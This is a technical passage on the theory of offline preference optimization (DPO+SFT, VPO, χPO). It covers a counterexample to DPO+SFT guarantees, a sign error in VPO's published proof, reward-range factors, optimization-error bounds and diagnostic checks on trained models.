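The SFT term can't break the tie. The two rewards differ only in that $a_1$ and $a_2$ are swapped, and the reference policy gives both responses the same probability, so the best attainable value and the baseline's average reward are the same under both rewards. Every part of the objective is therefore tied, whatever the value of $\alpha$. If reward 1 is true, a learner that picks reward 2 favours $a_2$, which is worth nothing. Always picking reward 1 would fail in the same way if reward 2 were true.

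Changing $\beta$ doesn't help either. For $\beta\le1/(2\log N)$, the learner gives $a_2$ so much probability that it falls at least 1/16 short of always answering $a_0$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the learner's policy too close to the reference policy on the first prompt. With $v=\log 2/(2\log N)$, the learner answers $a_0$ there at most two-thirds of the time and falls short by at least $0.04/\log N$. Halving an error of this form requires squaring the number of comparisons.

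Suppose $N=10{,}000$, $\beta=0.01$ and the learner picks reward 2. Its policy earns 0.02 on average, compared with 0.27 for always answering $a_0$ and 0.13 for the reference policy, so DPO+SFT also loses the guarantee of doing no worse than the baseline. On the same data, the exact max-min policy earns 0.27 for any positive $\alpha$, because it accounts for both rewards and doesn't rely on $a_2$. χPO can also pick reward 2, but its penalty keeps the probability of $a_2$ at about 0.2%, so it earns 0.27 too.

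The counterexample is consistent with Liu and colleagues' positive theorem, because a class of two rewards is not convex-like. Adding the average of the two rewards (last column) to the class fixes the failure. The average fits the tied data just as well and gives the baseline the same reward, but its best attainable value is lower, so minimizing the loss selects it for every positive $\alpha$. Its optimal policy answers $a_0$ almost every time on the second prompt.

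The December 2024 version of Liu and colleagues' paper contains a possible reply. It explicitly assumes convexity and notes that the class of all Lipschitz functions, whose values change at a limited rate, satisfies this assumption. But the functions that one network can represent are only a subset of that class, and generally not a convex one. Using all Lipschitz functions restores convexity, but the resulting bound doesn't shrink with more data, because the theorem requires a covering number at a resolution of order $1/N$, and for Lipschitz functions of $D$ variables the logarithm of that number grows like $N^D$.

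The counterexample rules out a guarantee that holds for every class of rewards and depends only on coverage and sample size. It doesn't show that DPO+SFT fails for the networks people train, because a large network can represent far more than two rewards and may come close to the average that fixes this example. The example also changes with $N$, since $a_1$ and $a_2$ become rarer as the dataset grows. In a fixed problem, more data would eventually settle which reward is right.

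### VPO's offline theorem

Cen and colleagues prove an offline guarantee for VPO with linear rewards, where the convexity problem doesn't arise. Feature vectors and coefficient vectors have lengths at most 1 and $C$, and $\alpha=\sqrt N$. The covariance $\Sigma_\lambda$ of the feature differences is the same as in pessimistic maximum likelihood, with $\lambda=1/N$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the shortfall relative to the best KL-regularized policy $\pi^*$ is at most of order

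$$\frac{C_1}{\sqrt N}\,\big\|\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\phi]\big\|_{\Sigma_\lambda^{-1}}+\frac{C_2}{\sqrt N},$$

$$C_1=e^C\big(\sqrt{d+\log(1/\delta)}+\kappa_D\big)+C,\qquad C_2=e^C\kappa_D^2+C\kappa_D+1,$$

$$\kappa_D=\big\|\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\phi]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{cal}}}[\phi]\big\|_{\Sigma_\lambda^{-1}}.$$

The norm in the first line measures how well the data cover the best policy, as expected for a single-policy guarantee. But $\kappa_D$ measures how far the *learned* policy has moved from the calibration policy, with more weight on directions that the comparisons cover poorly. Cen and colleagues bound it using the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$ of the covariance. Their proof gives $\kappa_D^2\le 4/(\lambda_{\min}+1/N)$, though the printed theorem omits the square.

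If $\lambda_{\min}$ stays above a fixed positive number, the bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. If the comparisons give no information about some direction in feature space, $\lambda_{\min}$ is zero and $\kappa_D^2$ can be as large as $4N$, so the second term can grow like $\sqrt N$. As printed, the theorem therefore gives a useful rate only when the data cover every direction, including those the best policy doesn't use.

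In the running example, judges compared C with B only four times. With B as the calibration policy, $\kappa_D^2$ for always answering C is $N/5$. If judges compare A with B another 9,900 times and add no comparisons involving C, the term $e^C\kappa_D^2/\sqrt N$ for this policy becomes about ten times larger, although the evidence about C hasn't changed. With many features, the eigenvalue bound is weak even when coverage is perfectly uniform. For 4,096 features, $4/\lambda_{\min}$ is at least 4,096. With 100,000 comparisons and $C=1$, the bound therefore allows an error of about 35, while rewards differ by at most 2.

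The $\kappa_D^2$ term comes from a sign error. One step of the proof bounds how much VPO's reward $\hat r$ overestimates the learned policy. Since $\hat r$ is the worst penalized reward for that policy, the overestimate is at most $[\ell(r^*)-\ell(\hat r)]/\alpha$. The published proof reverses the two losses. Correcting the order bounds the overestimate by $\zeta/\alpha$, where $\zeta$ is a margin large enough to put the true reward in the confidence set. The correction removes $\kappa_D$ from $C_2$ but not from $C_1$.

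A small change to the argument removes it from $C_1$ too. Let $u$ be the difference between VPO's coefficients and the maximum likelihood coefficients, and let $g$ be the comparator's mean features minus the calibration policy's. The difference $u$ can add up to $\|u\|\,\|g\|$ to the error on the comparator, with the two norms taken in $\Sigma_\lambda$ and its inverse. But it also worsens the fit by about $N\|u\|^2/(2\kappa)$ or more, with $\kappa$ as in FREEHAND's bound. That lowers the bound on the overestimate by the same amount divided by $\alpha$. Up to a small term from $\lambda$, the combined effect is at most

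$$\|u\|\,\|g\|-\frac{N\|u\|^2}{2\kappa\alpha}\ \le\ \frac{\kappa\alpha\|g\|^2}{2N}=\frac{\kappa\|g\|^2}{2\sqrt N}.$$

This depends only on the comparator. The coverage term is squared, as in Liu and colleagues' penalized guarantee. The extension of that guarantee to DPO+SFT also has no term for the learned policy, and it applies to linear rewards with bounded coefficients. The learned-policy term is therefore a weakness of this proof and not of VPO itself, though the repaired guarantee still requires linear rewards.

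### Reward range and tuning

Huang and colleagues call exponential dependence on the reward range $R$ intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. FREEHAND's error bound grows only like $e^R$, so a single-policy guarantee doesn't need the factor of about $e^{2R}$ in the bounds for χPO and the penalized max-min problem. VPO's factor of $e^C$ should be $e^{2C}$, because rewards between $-C$ and $C$ can differ by $2C$. With $R = 2C$, the corrected factor matches FREEHAND's.

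Most of the relaxed methods have a setting whose ideal value depends on the comparator's coverage, which nobody knows. FREEHAND's margin depends only on the size of the reward class and the confidence level, so it avoids this problem. Kang and Oh's theorem for APPO gives no guarantee if the developer sets the penalty weight too low. SPAC, the penalized max-min problem and χPO keep a guarantee without the ideal value, but with a worse dependence on coverage.

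If the comparator's coefficient is 100, χPO's untuned bound is ten times larger than its tuned one, and it needs 100 times as much data to match it. Huang and colleagues prove that, for policies derived from a class of bounded rewards, a single $\beta$ gives the tuned bound for every comparator. But that $\beta$ depends on the true reward and on every policy's coverage, and they don't know how to choose it from data.

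### Inexact training and finite samples

The theorems for DPO+SFT, VPO and χPO assume that training finds the exact minimum of the loss. For a saddle point of the penalized game, one can work out how accurate training has to be. Let $\hat\pi$ be the exact solution and $\pi'$ a trained policy whose total loss is $\epsilon$ above the minimum. The best value under the reward of $\pi'$ exceeds the value of $\hat\pi$ under that reward by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi')$. Since $\hat r$ is the worst penalized reward for $\hat\pi$, it follows that

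$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi')\ \le\ \frac{\epsilon}{\alpha\beta}.$$

Pinsker's inequality limits how far apart two distributions with a given KL divergence can be, so their expected rewards differ by at most $R\sqrt{\epsilon/(2\alpha\beta)}$. With $\alpha=300$ and $\beta=0.1$, keeping this difference within a tenth of the reward range requires $\epsilon\le0.6$. On 60,000 comparisons, that is an error of 0.00001 in the average loss, which is far too small to check on a batch. If there is no saddle point, this argument gives no bound on the difference.

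χPO is less sensitive to this kind of error. In the standard analysis of maximum likelihood, an excess of $\epsilon$ in the total loss has about the same effect as adding $\epsilon$ to $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)$. An excess of a few units therefore changes the bound little. Huang and colleagues also analyse a two-stage version that fits a reward model and then optimizes a policy with a smoothed χ² penalty. If the policy's objective is $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ below its maximum, the guarantee weakens by about $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$.

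That result also covers a finite sample of prompts. Sampling only $n_x$ unlabelled prompts adds about $R\sqrt{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n_x}$ to the error. If the logarithm is 10 and there are 60,000 prompts, this is about 1% of the reward range. Unlabelled prompts are cheap, so this term is usually easier to reduce than the error from too few comparisons.

Sampling responses is riskier. The two-stage theorem averages over all of the policy's responses to each prompt, while Ji and colleagues draw one response per prompt in each round of SPAC. An estimate from one response can be unbiased for a fixed policy but become unreliable when training optimizes the policy against that same response. The theory limits this problem by bounding the rewards, and therefore the log-ratio to the reference policy. The usual DPO+SFT code doesn't enforce such a bound, so a few recorded responses can have a large effect.

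The KL penalty raises a similar issue, because DPO's loss uses only recorded responses, while online methods can measure the divergence on the policy's own responses. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) cites a proof that offline methods such as DPO therefore need broader coverage than online ones. But it also questions whether this explains why online methods perform better, since they still do so on some tasks where staying near the reference policy isn't useful.

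### Checks on a trained model

To test whether swapping max and min caused a problem, a developer can freeze the DPO+SFT policy and search for a reward that makes the penalized objective lower than the policy's own implicit reward does. At a saddle point, no such reward exists. In the counterexample, the search would find reward 1, which fits the data as well as reward 2 but gives the learned policy a much lower value. Finding such a reward doesn't prove that the swap caused the problem, since imperfect training can have the same effect, and failing to find one is only weak evidence that the swap was harmless.

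A developer can test the whole pipeline by picking a reward model to act as the truth, relabeling the recorded comparisons with it, training on the new labels and measuring the policy's reward under that model. If the policy is worse than the baseline, or its true lead is below the computed lower bound, either an assumption is wrong or the training is inadequate. Passing the test doesn't show that human preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model or that the network can represent them.

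When the reference policy generated the data, one can estimate the coverage coefficient by averaging $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over responses from the trained policy. A large estimate is a warning of poor coverage, but a small one may have missed rare responses with very large ratios. If one response in a thousand has a ratio of a million, such responses add 1,000 to the coefficient, but a sample of 500 will contain none of them about 61% of the time. When other models generated the data, this ratio doesn't measure coverage. One can instead compute the feature norm from differences within the recorded pairs, but it doesn't reflect distinctions that the features leave out.

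When the coverage is unknown, fresh judgements of policies trained at several penalty weights can guide the choice of weight. With ten policies and a common opponent, about 1,200 comparisons per policy are enough to estimate all ten win rates to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The weight with the highest estimated win rate is then nearly the best of those tried. The comparisons can't rule out a better policy, and the result may not hold for other kinds of prompts.

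Repeating the training with new random seeds gives a rough estimate of the optimization error. If the policies' win rates differ by more than the judging noise, at least some runs are far from the best solution. Similar win rates are weaker evidence that the error is small, since every run can fall short in the same way.
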